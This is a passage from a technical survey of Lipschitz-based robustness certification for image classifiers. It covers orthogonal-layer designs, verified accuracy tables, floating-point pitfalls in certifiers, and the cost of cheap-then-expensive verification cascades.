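GloRo was also much faster at certification. With a network of six convolutional and two fully connected layers, it certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images in 0.4 seconds on a GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card. BCP took 5.8 seconds. A convex-relaxation method that Wong and co-authors published in 2018 took 2,516 seconds, roughly 6,000 times as long as GloRo, but the comparison is approximate because that method ran on a different card, a Titan RTX. These measurements are from 2021, and each method was certifying a network trained with that same method.

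The GloRo network took about an hour and a half to train, at 6.9 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) for 800 epochs. Ordinary training took about three and a half minutes, BCP took 2.6 hours, and the convex-relaxation method took 8.6 hours.

### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Another approach is to fix the bound before training starts. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product of layer norms is at most 1, and the program can use L = 1 throughout.

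Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the resulting matrix shrinks changes in directions with smaller singular values. If a layer halves the changes in one direction, ten such layers in a row can shrink them by a factor of 1,024, and a margin that depends on them becomes tiny. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1, so that every change keeps its length.

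Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they impose the constraint. Adding a penalty to the loss only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so the program still has to compute a bound afterwards. Parameterisation instead trains free numbers and converts them into an orthogonal matrix. The Cayley transform, for example, turns a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). In two dimensions, A has a single free number t, and every value of t gives a rotation. If t = 0.5, the result is [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]].

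Some parameterised layers include the activation function. A convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b)

This layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For any on-off pattern of the ReLUs, the subtracted part scales the input along each of a set of perpendicular directions by a factor between 0 and 2, so subtracting it from x leaves factors between −1 and 1. The general rule for skip connections gives a looser bound of 1 + 2 = 3.

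The remaining methods build the constraint into the optimiser, which moves from one orthogonal matrix to another at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They multiplied each orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small update, which they approximated with a few terms of its power series. Once per epoch, they replaced each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

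Instead of using ordinary convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It uses shifts because Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign.

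The activation also matters, because ReLU erases changes to negative values. LipNeXt replaces some values with their absolute values and leaves the rest unchanged, which preserves the length of any change too small to alter a sign. GloRo networks use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs.

### Why the loss must still reward margin

With L = 1 for the whole list of scores, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Every certificate is valid, but its radius may be small. A query at ε = 36/255, or 0.14, needs a margin above 0.20. To reach that margin, the network has to keep the boundary between classes far from the images, because the fixed bound prevents it from increasing the margin by enlarging its weights. Moving the boundary away from one image may bring it closer to another.

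Ordinary cross-entropy barely distinguishes between good and bad ways of dividing margin among images. For example, a two-class network might give two images margins of 0.07 and 0.35, or 0.21 each. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.596 in the first case and 0.594 in the second, although the Lipschitz bound certifies only one image in the first case and both in the second. A hinge loss that penalizes any shortfall below 0.20 averages 0.065 in the first case and zero in the second.

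Brau and colleagues describe several losses with this aim. One subtracts the required margin from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, and divides all the scores by an adjustable temperature. Higher temperatures improve verified accuracy at large radii but lower ordinary accuracy. A newer loss, logit annealing, reduces the reward for images whose margin is already well above the required one, so training concentrates on the others.

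### Verified accuracy in 2026

Hu and colleagues reported some of the highest verified robust accuracies for Lipschitz-based methods in January 2026. Their CIFAR-10 results, for Euclidean perturbations, are:

| Training images | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 only | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
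| With generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| With generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are still small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a perturbation of size 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by about two-thirds of one brightness level.

Without extra data, the larger network had higher ordinary accuracy but lower verified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding images from a generative model reversed this. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy, but doubt this can continue indefinitely.

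ImageNet is much harder. The comparison includes two earlier Lipschitz-based networks, LiResNet and BRONet:

| Network | Parameters | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
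| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's advantage is large at ε = 1, but at ε = 36/255 it leads BRONet by only half a percentage point. BRONet has far fewer parameters but had extra training data. The two LipNeXt rows are for separate networks, each trained for its own radius. Training for the larger radius reduced ordinary accuracy from 57 to 41 per cent.

In their October 2026 survey, Brau and colleagues chose not to rank the methods because the best choice depends on the available memory, the architecture and the target radius. They also caution that LipNeXt trains with reduced numerical precision, so its Lipschitz constant of 1 depends on the arithmetic used.

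### Does penalising the product make it tight?

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product of layer norms "becomes tight when penalized" in networks with more parameters than they need. Different weights can compute the same function with a smaller product of norms, as with rescaled ReLU units, and a penalty can push training towards those weights.

They prove this for networks without activation functions. For example, the layers diag(2, 1) and diag(½, 1) together leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 2. Kuang and colleagues show that, for any number of square layers that together compute the identity, the smallest possible product is 1. The product reaches this minimum exactly when all the singular values within each layer are equal.

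In a ReLU network, even the smallest possible product of layer norms can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. The margin |x| − 1 from the LipSDP example has slope 1 for large positive x and slope −1 for large negative x. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, units with positive incoming weights produce the first slope and units with negative incoming weights produce the second. The absolute values of each unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight therefore add up to at least 2. The product of the two layer norms is never smaller than this sum, so no penalty can bring it below 2, however many units the layer has. A network with absolute value as its activation needs only one unit, and its product is 1.

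Kuang and colleagues therefore also change the activation, replacing each value v with the pair (cos v, sin v), which preserves the length of very small changes. The loss includes μ times the product. Every 200 steps, the program multiplies μ by the ratio of the current product to its target, which raises μ when the product is above the target and lowers it when the product is below.

The best evidence that training can tighten the bound comes from Leino and colleagues, who compared the product with the steepest slope an optimiser could find. The true constant is at least as large as that slope, so the last column gives an upper limit on how much the product overestimates the constant.

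| Dataset | Training | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Maximum overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 390 times |
| MNIST | GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 times |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 12 million | 1,100 | 11,000 times |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 times |
| TinyImageNet | ordinary | 22 million | 360 | 61,000 times |
| TinyImageNet | GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 times |

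Training for a small bound probably explains most of the difference but may not explain all of it, because the GloRo networks with the best results used MinMax and the ordinary networks used ReLU. GloRo networks with ReLU still matched or beat the verified accuracy of BCP and the convex-relaxation method, which would be impossible with a bound thousands of times too large. In the SDP-CROWN experiments, where training also kept the product small, LipSDP improved on the product only slightly.

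The tests by Kuang and colleagues are less direct. They trained small MNIST classifiers with target Lipschitz bounds from 10 to 100 and compared the training loss. Their method had the lowest loss for seven of the ten targets, all above 20, while convex potential layers had the lowest loss for the three smallest. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent for every method and target.

These losses give a rough idea of the certified radii. An image with a small cross-entropy loss ℓ has a margin of at least about −ln ℓ, and dividing this by √2 times the target bound gives a radius:

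| Target bound | Method | Average training loss | Approximate radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Convex potential layers | 0.00031 | 0.57 |
| 10 | Cosine and sine, penalised product | 0.00055 | 0.53 |
| 10 | ReLU, penalised product | 0.0033 | 0.40 |
| 100 | Cosine and sine, penalised product | 0.0000000084 | 0.13 |
| 100 | ReLU, penalised product | 0.000000015 | 0.13 |

Each loss is an average over many training images, so the radii aren't certificates. But they suggest that the smallest target matters most for verification, and at that target the penalised ReLU network does noticeably worse than networks whose layers have a built-in constraint.

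A further experiment suggests that training doesn't always find a tight solution even when one exists. Kuang and colleagues trained networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 to compress and reconstruct digits. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network could copy it by using biases large enough to keep every unit on. But when the compressed version had 128 numbers, the penalised ReLU network's reconstruction error was 40 per cent higher than that of principal component analysis. With cosine and sine in place of ReLU, the error was 21 per cent lower than that of principal component analysis.

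Penalising the product therefore makes it a much tighter bound, often tight enough to be useful, but not necessarily exact. Its tightness also depends on the activation and the training procedure.

### What remains for a further verifier

Verified robust accuracy is a lower limit on the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. Only the images between them can benefit from a stronger verifier. The percentages that Leino and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255 correspond to these numbers of test images:

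| Outcome | Ordinary training | GloRo |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 1,430 | 2,300 |
| Correct, but the attack succeeds | 5,380 | 780 |
| Correct and certified by the Lipschitz bound | 0 | 5,840 |
| Correct but undecided | 3,190 | 1,080 |

For the GloRo network, a perfect verifier could raise verified robust accuracy by at most 10.8 percentage points, from 58.4 to 69.2 per cent. A stronger attack would lower this limit. At 200 seconds per image, verifying the 1,080 undecided images would take 60 hours. Without the Lipschitz check, verifying all 6,920 images that survive the attack would take 384 hours.

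A better global bound could settle only some of the undecided images. Leino and colleagues calculate that replacing the product with the steepest slope found would raise verified accuracy to about 64 per cent. That slope cannot exceed the true constant, so no valid global bound on the scores could do better. Certifying the remaining five percentage points would require a method that analyses the region around each image, such as a local Lipschitz bound or a complete verifier. Leino and colleagues suggest falling back on verifiers that need more computation for these images.

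The gap depends on the radius and the dataset. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, it is 19.1 points. When only ordinary accuracy is available, the difference between ordinary and verified accuracy gives a looser limit. For the largest LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10, this limit is 11 points at 36/255 and 37 points at 108/255, so a second verifier could add much more at the larger radius.

The second verifier must also support the network's activation functions. Many verifiers are written for ReLU, and MinMax can be expressed with ReLUs: max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Cosine and sine cannot be expressed exactly with ReLUs, so they need a verifier that can bound smooth functions.

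## Rounding errors and a formally verified certifier

The certified radius comes from a theorem about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Rounding can make the computed Lipschitz bound too small or the computed margin too large, and it also changes the network's own scores. If triage wrongly leaves an input undecided, a slower verifier still examines it and only time is lost, but nothing rechecks an input that triage wrongly certifies.

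### How a certificate goes wrong in code

For a linear classifier, the radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary, so any upward rounding error makes it too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) computed such radii with ordinary floating-point code, moved each input towards the boundary by that distance, and tried many nearby roundings of the result. They found a label change within the computed radius for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers, and for up to 15 per cent on a neural network with radii from a bound-propagation verifier. They also measured the perturbations in floating point, which may round their size down. When they used an upper bound on the size instead, the attack succeeded less often but still found some label changes within the radius.

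Subtracting a small constant from every radius doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after reducing the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound at every step, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up.

Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues had published for GloRo networks and found three ways to obtain false certificates:

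- During power iteration, the code divided a vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with very small weights, the extra 10⁻⁹ made the estimated norm too small.
- The code certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every ε, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- For weights near 10⁻³⁸, rounding gave a Lipschitz bound of zero, so the code certified everything.

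To exploit the first error, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinarily trained digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the code then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42 per cent at ε = 1.58. An attack found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

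### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each procedure must guarantee and an automatic prover checks that the code does so for every input.

Their program first computes a bound L_j on the margin between every pair of classes, using the last layer's weights directly as Tsuzuku and colleagues did. Given a list of scores and a value of ε, it then certifies the output if the margin over every rival j is strictly greater than ε·L_j.

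Dafny's prover confirms that whenever the program certifies a list of scores, the predicted class stays the same within Euclidean distance ε of every input that produces those scores. The program doesn't need the input itself, because the Lipschitz bound is global.

### Safe upper bounds on singular values

Power iteration approaches a layer's largest singular value from below, so Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm alone is too loose to be useful, because on networks of this kind it overestimates each hidden layer's largest singular value by a factor of 4 to 16, and the errors multiply across layers.

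Replacing a matrix M with MᵀM squares all its singular values, which makes the largest one stand out more from the rest. After n such rounds, the program computes the Frobenius norm and takes its square root n times to undo the squaring. For a layer with singular values 2 and 1.9, the bounds are:

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 2.759 | 2.321 | 2.131 | 2.046 | 2.011 | 2.001 |

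Five rounds of power iteration on the same layer gave 1.974 in the earlier example.

The program avoids rounding by storing every number as an exact fraction. The fractions get longer with each multiplication, so after each round the program divides the matrix by an upper bound r on its Frobenius norm and truncates every entry to 16 decimal places. It also computes an upper bound e on the Frobenius norm of the part it cut off. If v is an upper bound on the largest singular value of the truncated matrix, then √(r·(v + e)) is an upper bound on the largest singular value of the matrix at the start of the round.

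Square roots are rarely exact fractions, so the program computes upper bounds on them with Heron's method. It starts with a number r no smaller than √x and repeatedly replaces r with the average of r and x/r. That average is never below √x, so the program can stop after any step and still have an upper bound. For √2, starting from 2, the first three averages are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216. The program stops when a step changes the value by no more than 10⁻¹¹. On a toy network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, this gives a Lipschitz bound of 7.3 × 10⁻¹² instead of the true 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸. This bound is far too large but safe, whereas the GloRo code gave zero, which is too small.

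### What users still have to trust

Tobler and colleagues gave Dafny three standard mathematical facts without proof: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that a matrix's Frobenius norm is at least its largest singular value, and that the largest singular value of MᵀM is the square of M's. Users also have to trust Dafny's prover and compiler.

The formal verification also relies on its description of the network, which covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases and assumes that the network computes its scores in exact arithmetic.

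### Results of the verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with the GloRo method and ran the certifier on a 2021 laptop. "Certified" in this table counts every certified test image, including misclassified ones:

| Dataset and ε | Time to compute the bounds | Certified | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
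| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

Once the bounds are stored, certifying each output takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading the scores and printing the answer, so 10,000 outputs take about 80 seconds. This time doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the program reads only the final scores.

On MNIST, the formally verified certifier was almost as tight as the unverified GloRo code, which certified 95.76 per cent of the 10,000 images, only two more. Attacks failed on 97.46 per cent, so at most 172 images were neither certified nor successfully attacked and would need a further verifier.

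The first layer takes most of the 19 hours for CIFAR-10 because it has 3,072 inputs, and multiplying matrices of that size in exact fractions is very slow.

### When the deployed network rounds

Even when the certifier uses exact arithmetic, the network still rounds its computations. Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this rounding can invalidate certificates from the Dafny program, which he helped write.

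A network that runs in floating point has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number. In real arithmetic, the output equals the input. In float32, the 32-bit format that most of these networks use, representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so an input of 1 gives 0 and an input of 1.0000001 gives 2.

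A Lipschitz bound usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall, but this slack does not always absorb rounding errors. For the three networks from the Dafny experiments, Murray searched near the decision boundary for pairs of inputs where the program certified one input but the float32 network gave a different label to the other, which lay within the certified distance. He stopped after finding 30 pairs for each network. The distances were tiny, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

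He then searched around ordinary test images at the usual values of ε, allowing only images with whole-number brightness levels. He found no false certificates on the three networks as trained. This result suggests that rounding rarely matters for such networks at those values of ε, although the search can miss counterexamples.

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors large. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and set the output biases to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic the scores barely change, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same because it doesn't depend on biases. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the output layer's calculations accumulate large rounding errors before the output biases cancel the added values.

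The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, and the real-arithmetic check certified 9,549 of them at ε = 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within 0.3 that the float32 network labelled differently. Similar changes gave at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. No check that uses only the scores and the Lipschitz bound can reliably detect the problem, because altering the network barely changes either.

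### The corrected condition

Murray keeps the Lipschitz bound for the real-arithmetic network and adds an allowance for rounding. Let m̂_j be the margin between the scores that the floating-point network produces. The corrected check certifies x at ε if, for every rival j,

m̂_j(x) > ε·L_j + E_x + E_ball

E_x bounds the difference between the floating-point and exact margins at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. Both bounds depend on j. The proof starts from the floating-point margin at x and subtracts E_x to get a lower bound on the exact margin at x. It then subtracts ε·L_j to get a lower bound on the exact margin anywhere in the ball, and subtracts E_ball to get a lower bound on the floating-point margin there.

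For example, with L_j = 10 and ε = 0.3, a margin of 3.01 passes the original check by 0.01. If the two allowances add up to 0.02, the margin fails the corrected check and the query stays undecided.

To compute the allowances, the program follows the rounding error through the network. Let D_i bound the error in the outputs of layer i, and let s_i bound the size of those outputs for any input in the ball. Leaving out small terms and biases, the recurrence is

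D_i ≈ ‖W_i‖·D_{i−1} + n·u·‖|W_i|‖·s_{i−1}

Here n is the number of inputs to the layer, u is the largest relative error of one rounding (about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for float32), and |W_i| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The first term is the error carried forward from earlier layers, and the second is the new error from this layer. The program also checks that no number can exceed the largest value the format allows.

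E_ball grows with ε, so a program that needs a radius can choose a cap R, compute E_ball for R, and use

min(R, (m̂_j(x) − E_x − E_ball)/L_j)

for the rival that gives the smallest value. Any ε strictly below this number is safe, provided the overflow check passes at R.

The corrected check rejected every false certificate in Murray's experiments. It certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual values of ε, because their large biases make the allowances enormous.

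### How many certificates the correction costs

Murray ran the corrected check on the full test sets of six float32 networks. The EMNIST networks classify handwritten characters, and HIGGS is a table of particle-physics measurements.

| Network and ε | Real-arithmetic check | Corrected check | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
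| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The correction removes 24 certificates on MNIST and 2,722 on CIFAR-10. Most of these were probably true, but the program can no longer prove them because the allowance for rounding assumes the worst case at every step.

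The loss on CIFAR-10 comes from its larger inputs and smaller ε rather than the size of the network, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers. A CIFAR-10 image has a typical Euclidean norm of 29, about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Larger inputs produce larger rounding errors, and a smaller ε makes ε·L_j smaller relative to those errors. On CIFAR-10 the average allowance for rounding error is 1.09 times the average ε·L_j, so it roughly doubles the margin an image needs.

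The last column shows a way to recover some of the loss before deployment. The program also runs each input in float64, a 64-bit format with much smaller rounding errors. It measures the difference between the float32 and float64 values in the last hidden layer, and uses the measured sizes of the layer outputs to tighten s_i. If the deployed network runs in float64, the correction removes no certificates on any of the six networks.

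Murray also made the bounds much faster to compute. His program runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven limit on its rounding error. It uses MMᵀ instead of MᵀM when MMᵀ is smaller. The CIFAR-10 norms took 19.5 seconds on a newer laptop. Each input then took 2 to 8 milliseconds for the corrected check alone, and up to 16 milliseconds with the float64 measurements.

Tobler and colleagues proved their certifier's code correct for a network in real arithmetic. Murray used the proof assistant Rocq to check his theorems about floating-point networks, but the certifier that applies them is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. He wrote it with generative AI and tested it against the Dafny program's results. His theorems also assume standard rounding, whereas TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero. Murray covers that case only with a proof on paper.

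### Rounding rules for triage

A triage program should make every rounding error count against certification:

1. Compute each L_j with a method that approaches from above, and round every step up.
2. Round the margin down, and subtract the allowances for the network's own rounding.
3. Round ε·L_j up, and certify only if the margin is strictly greater. Comparing these two numbers avoids a division; a program that reports a radius should round the division down.
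4. Leave ties and near-ties undecided and send them to the verifier.

Rounding errors can also affect the attack, so before a program reports "not robust", it should confirm that the perturbation changes the label on the deployed network and round the perturbation's size up when comparing it with ε.

The verifier may have the same weakness as the filter. α,β-CROWN and most other verifiers analyse the network in real arithmetic, so they can wrongly approve a near-tie. Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers that detect the number format or the order of additions and change their behaviour in response. One was 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested, including β-CROWN and MIPVerify, wrongly approved at least two of these networks.

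A verifier that accounts for the network's rounding may instead leave the near-ties undecided. Murray tested GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier of this kind, on the same CIFAR-10 network. With GPUPoly, verified robust accuracy fell from 41.26 per cent in real arithmetic to 3.00 per cent for float32, even though he set it to undercount the rounding errors. The Lipschitz check with float64 measurements reached 27.52 per cent. For near-ties on such a network, running the deployed model in float64 may help more than using a stronger verifier.

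## Cheap checks before expensive ones

A cascade runs several checks on each query, usually from the fastest to the slowest, and stops at the first one that settles it. Triage with a Lipschitz bound is a cascade. Two published examples show how many queries can stop early, but neither measures how much time a Lipschitz filter saves. That depends on how long the slower verifier would have spent on the queries the filter settles, which are often the ones that verifier would have finished quickly.

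### A Lipschitz check, an attack and an exact solver

Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, designed a cascade for systems that check every input while they are running. If the network may not be robust at the current input, the system has to fall back on a fail-safe, such as stopping or asking a person to decide. With an incomplete verifier alone, this would also happen for every robust input that the verifier fails to certify. The cascade has three stages:

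1. The Lipschitz check from GloRo networks tries to certify the input for p = 2.
2. If that fails, the PGD attack searches for a counterexample.
3. If the attack also fails, the constraint solver Marabou tries to settle the query.

The first check therefore uses a Lipschitz bound. Mangal and Păsăreanu trained both of their networks with the GloRo method. One network classifies MNIST digits and has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. The other, from the SafeSCAD project on cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver, predicts how alert the driver is from measurements such as speed, lane position, eye movement and heart rate. The test sets had 10,000 digits and 11,819 driver records.

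| Network and ε | Lipschitz check certifies | Attack succeeds | Marabou runs | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.77% | 0.01% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.46% | 0.18% |
| SafeSCAD, 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 9.87% | 1.38% |
| SafeSCAD, 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 12.13% | 1.23% |

Some queries stay undecided because Marabou handles only linear constraints, so it can't represent a Euclidean ball. Mangal and Păsăreanu instead ran it on two boxes, the largest that fits inside the ball and the smallest that contains it. A counterexample in the inner box or a proof for the outer box settles the query, but any other result leaves it open. For a digit image at ε = 0.3, each pixel can change by at most 0.011 in the inner box and 0.3 in the outer one.

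Almost every query that Marabou settled was non-robust. It proved robustness for about two of the driver records (0.02 per cent) at ε = 0.05, and for no input in the other three tests. The last stage therefore prevented almost no false alarms. It mainly found counterexamples that PGD had missed, and a stronger attack might have found some of them in less time.

These results also suggest that the Lipschitz check was very tight on these small networks. Of the inputs it failed to certify, only those that Marabou proved robust or left undecided could be robust, and they make up at most 1.4 per cent of the inputs in any of the four tests.

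Running the Lipschitz check before the attack makes sense because it takes so little time. Suppose it takes one unit of time and the attack takes 100. For SafeSCAD at ε = 0.15, the two checks then take an average of 59 units per input if the Lipschitz check runs first and 101 if the attack does. Mangal and Păsăreanu don't report running times, so we know how rarely the solver ran but not how much time the cascade saved.

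### Linear programming before semidefinite programming

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) combines two incomplete verifiers for p = ∞. The first stage uses linear programming (LP) rather than a Lipschitz bound. It replaces each ReLU with linear constraints and bounds the lead a rival class could gain within the ball. Unlike a global Lipschitz bound, the LP bound must be recalculated for every input and every ε.

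The second stage is a semidefinite program (SDP), which takes about 35 minutes per rival class on a six-core processor. A digit has nine rivals, so one input can take more than five hours. The network is small, with two layers and 500 hidden units. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the results were:

| Method | Certified | Average time per input |
|---|---|---|
| LP alone | 14% | not reported |
| SDP alone | 22% | 156 min |
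| LP, then SDP | 36% | 134 min |
| LP, then SDP with fewer constraints | 36% | 72 min |

Overall, the time falls from 156 to 72 minutes, and the certified share rises from 22 to 36 per cent. Adding the LP check saves only 22 of the 84 minutes, while dropping constraints that barely affect the SDP's result saves the other 62.

The certified share rose because the two methods certified entirely different inputs, as 14% and 22% add up to exactly 36%. According to Maleki and colleagues, this happened because the SDP solver failed to converge on some inputs that the LP could certify, and because results depend on how well the verifier matches the network's training method. All the reported percentages are even whole numbers, which suggests a sample of perhaps 50 inputs, so they are rough.

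A second stage doesn't always add certificates. On a network of the same size trained with an LP-based method, the LP certified 78 per cent at ε = 0.25, and adding the SDP left the share at 78 per cent.

An attack between the two stages could have avoided many of the SDP runs. Maleki and colleagues report how often PGD succeeded, though they don't use it as a stage. A successful attack can't overlap with a valid certificate, so subtracting both shares from 100 gives the share that would still need the SDP:

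| Training method and ε | LP certifies | PGD succeeds | SDP runs without PGD | SDP runs with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-based, 0.1 | 42% | 10% | 58% | 48% |
| SDP-based, 0.25 | 14% | 58% | 86% | 28% |
| LP-based, 0.1 | 82% | 12% | 18% | 6% |
| LP-based, 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

In the last row, the LP and the attack settle every query between them, and the SDP isn't needed at all.

### The cost formula

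Maleki and colleagues calculate the total time of a cascade as

total time = N_1·T_1 + N_2·T_2 + … + N_k·T_k

where N_j is the number of inputs that reach check j and T_j is that check's average time per input. N_1 is the whole batch, and each later N_j excludes the inputs that earlier checks certified.

The formula shows that an extra check can take more time than it saves. Maleki and colleagues also tried the SDP in three steps, adding constraints each time. At ε = 0.25, the first step took 18 minutes per input and certified none. The second took 66 minutes per input and certified 22 per cent. The full SDP then took 156 minutes on each remaining input and certified no more. The three steps averaged 206 minutes per input, compared with 156 for the full SDP alone.

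The 72-minute cascade skips the full SDP but still includes the first step. Without that step, the formula gives about 57 minutes (0.86 × 66), and the cascade certifies the same inputs.

The reported cascade times appear to have been calculated from the formula, so they can't be used to test it. The LP leaves 86 per cent of the inputs for an SDP that averages 155.89 minutes. Multiplying the two gives 134.07 minutes, and the reported time is 134.06. The other times for the LP-then-SDP cascade match just as closely when the LP's own time is left out as negligible.

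### Applying the formula to a Lipschitz filter

A Lipschitz filter has a one-off cost as well as a cost per input. Let C be the time needed to compute L, c the time to check one input, s the share of queries the filter settles and t the verifier's average time per query. For N queries, the formula gives

time saved = N·(s·t − c) − C

If s·t is larger than c, the filter saves time once N exceeds C/(s·t − c). Otherwise, it never saves time. The break-even sizes given earlier for LipSDP use the same formula with c set to zero.

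The formally verified certifier provides realistic values for C and s, and its time per output, about 8 milliseconds, can serve as c. Tobler and colleagues cite median times of between 10 milliseconds and 7.3 seconds per output for other certification methods on comparable networks. Using those two values for t gives these break-even sizes:

| Network and ε | C | s | Queries needed if t = 7.3 s | Queries needed if t = 0.01 s |
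|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 17 min | 95.74% | 150 | 650,000 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 20 min | 83.65% | 200 | 3.3 million |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 19 h | 46.12% | 20,400 | never saves time |

Murray's faster program computes the CIFAR-10 norms in 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours. His corrected check certifies only 18.90 per cent of the images, but at 7.3 seconds per query, it would still make up the time spent computing the norms after about 15 queries.

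A tighter bound must also save more time than it takes to compute. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), a verifier uses a Lipschitz constant to check a control policy. The paper's method computes a constant in 0.2 seconds, while LipBaB, a solver that keeps improving its answer, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. A typical problem takes 3 to 10 verifier runs of about 20 seconds each, or 60 to 200 seconds in total. Even at 200 seconds, the better constant would have to halve the verifier's time to be worth computing.

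### Why the average runtime can mislead

The formula assumes that the queries the filter settles would have taken the verifier an average amount of time. Suppose the verifier would settle 400 of the 1,000 queries in a batch in 0.5 seconds each and the other 600 in 60 seconds each. The total is 36,200 seconds, or about ten hours, which averages 36.2 seconds per query.

If the filter settles the 400 fast queries, it saves 200 seconds, or about 0.6 per cent. The average-runtime formula predicts a saving of 400 × 36.2 = 14,480 seconds, or 40 per cent, which is 72 times too much. The actual saving depends on which 400 queries the filter settles:

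| Queries settled by the filter | Time saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 400 fast | 200 s | 0.6% |
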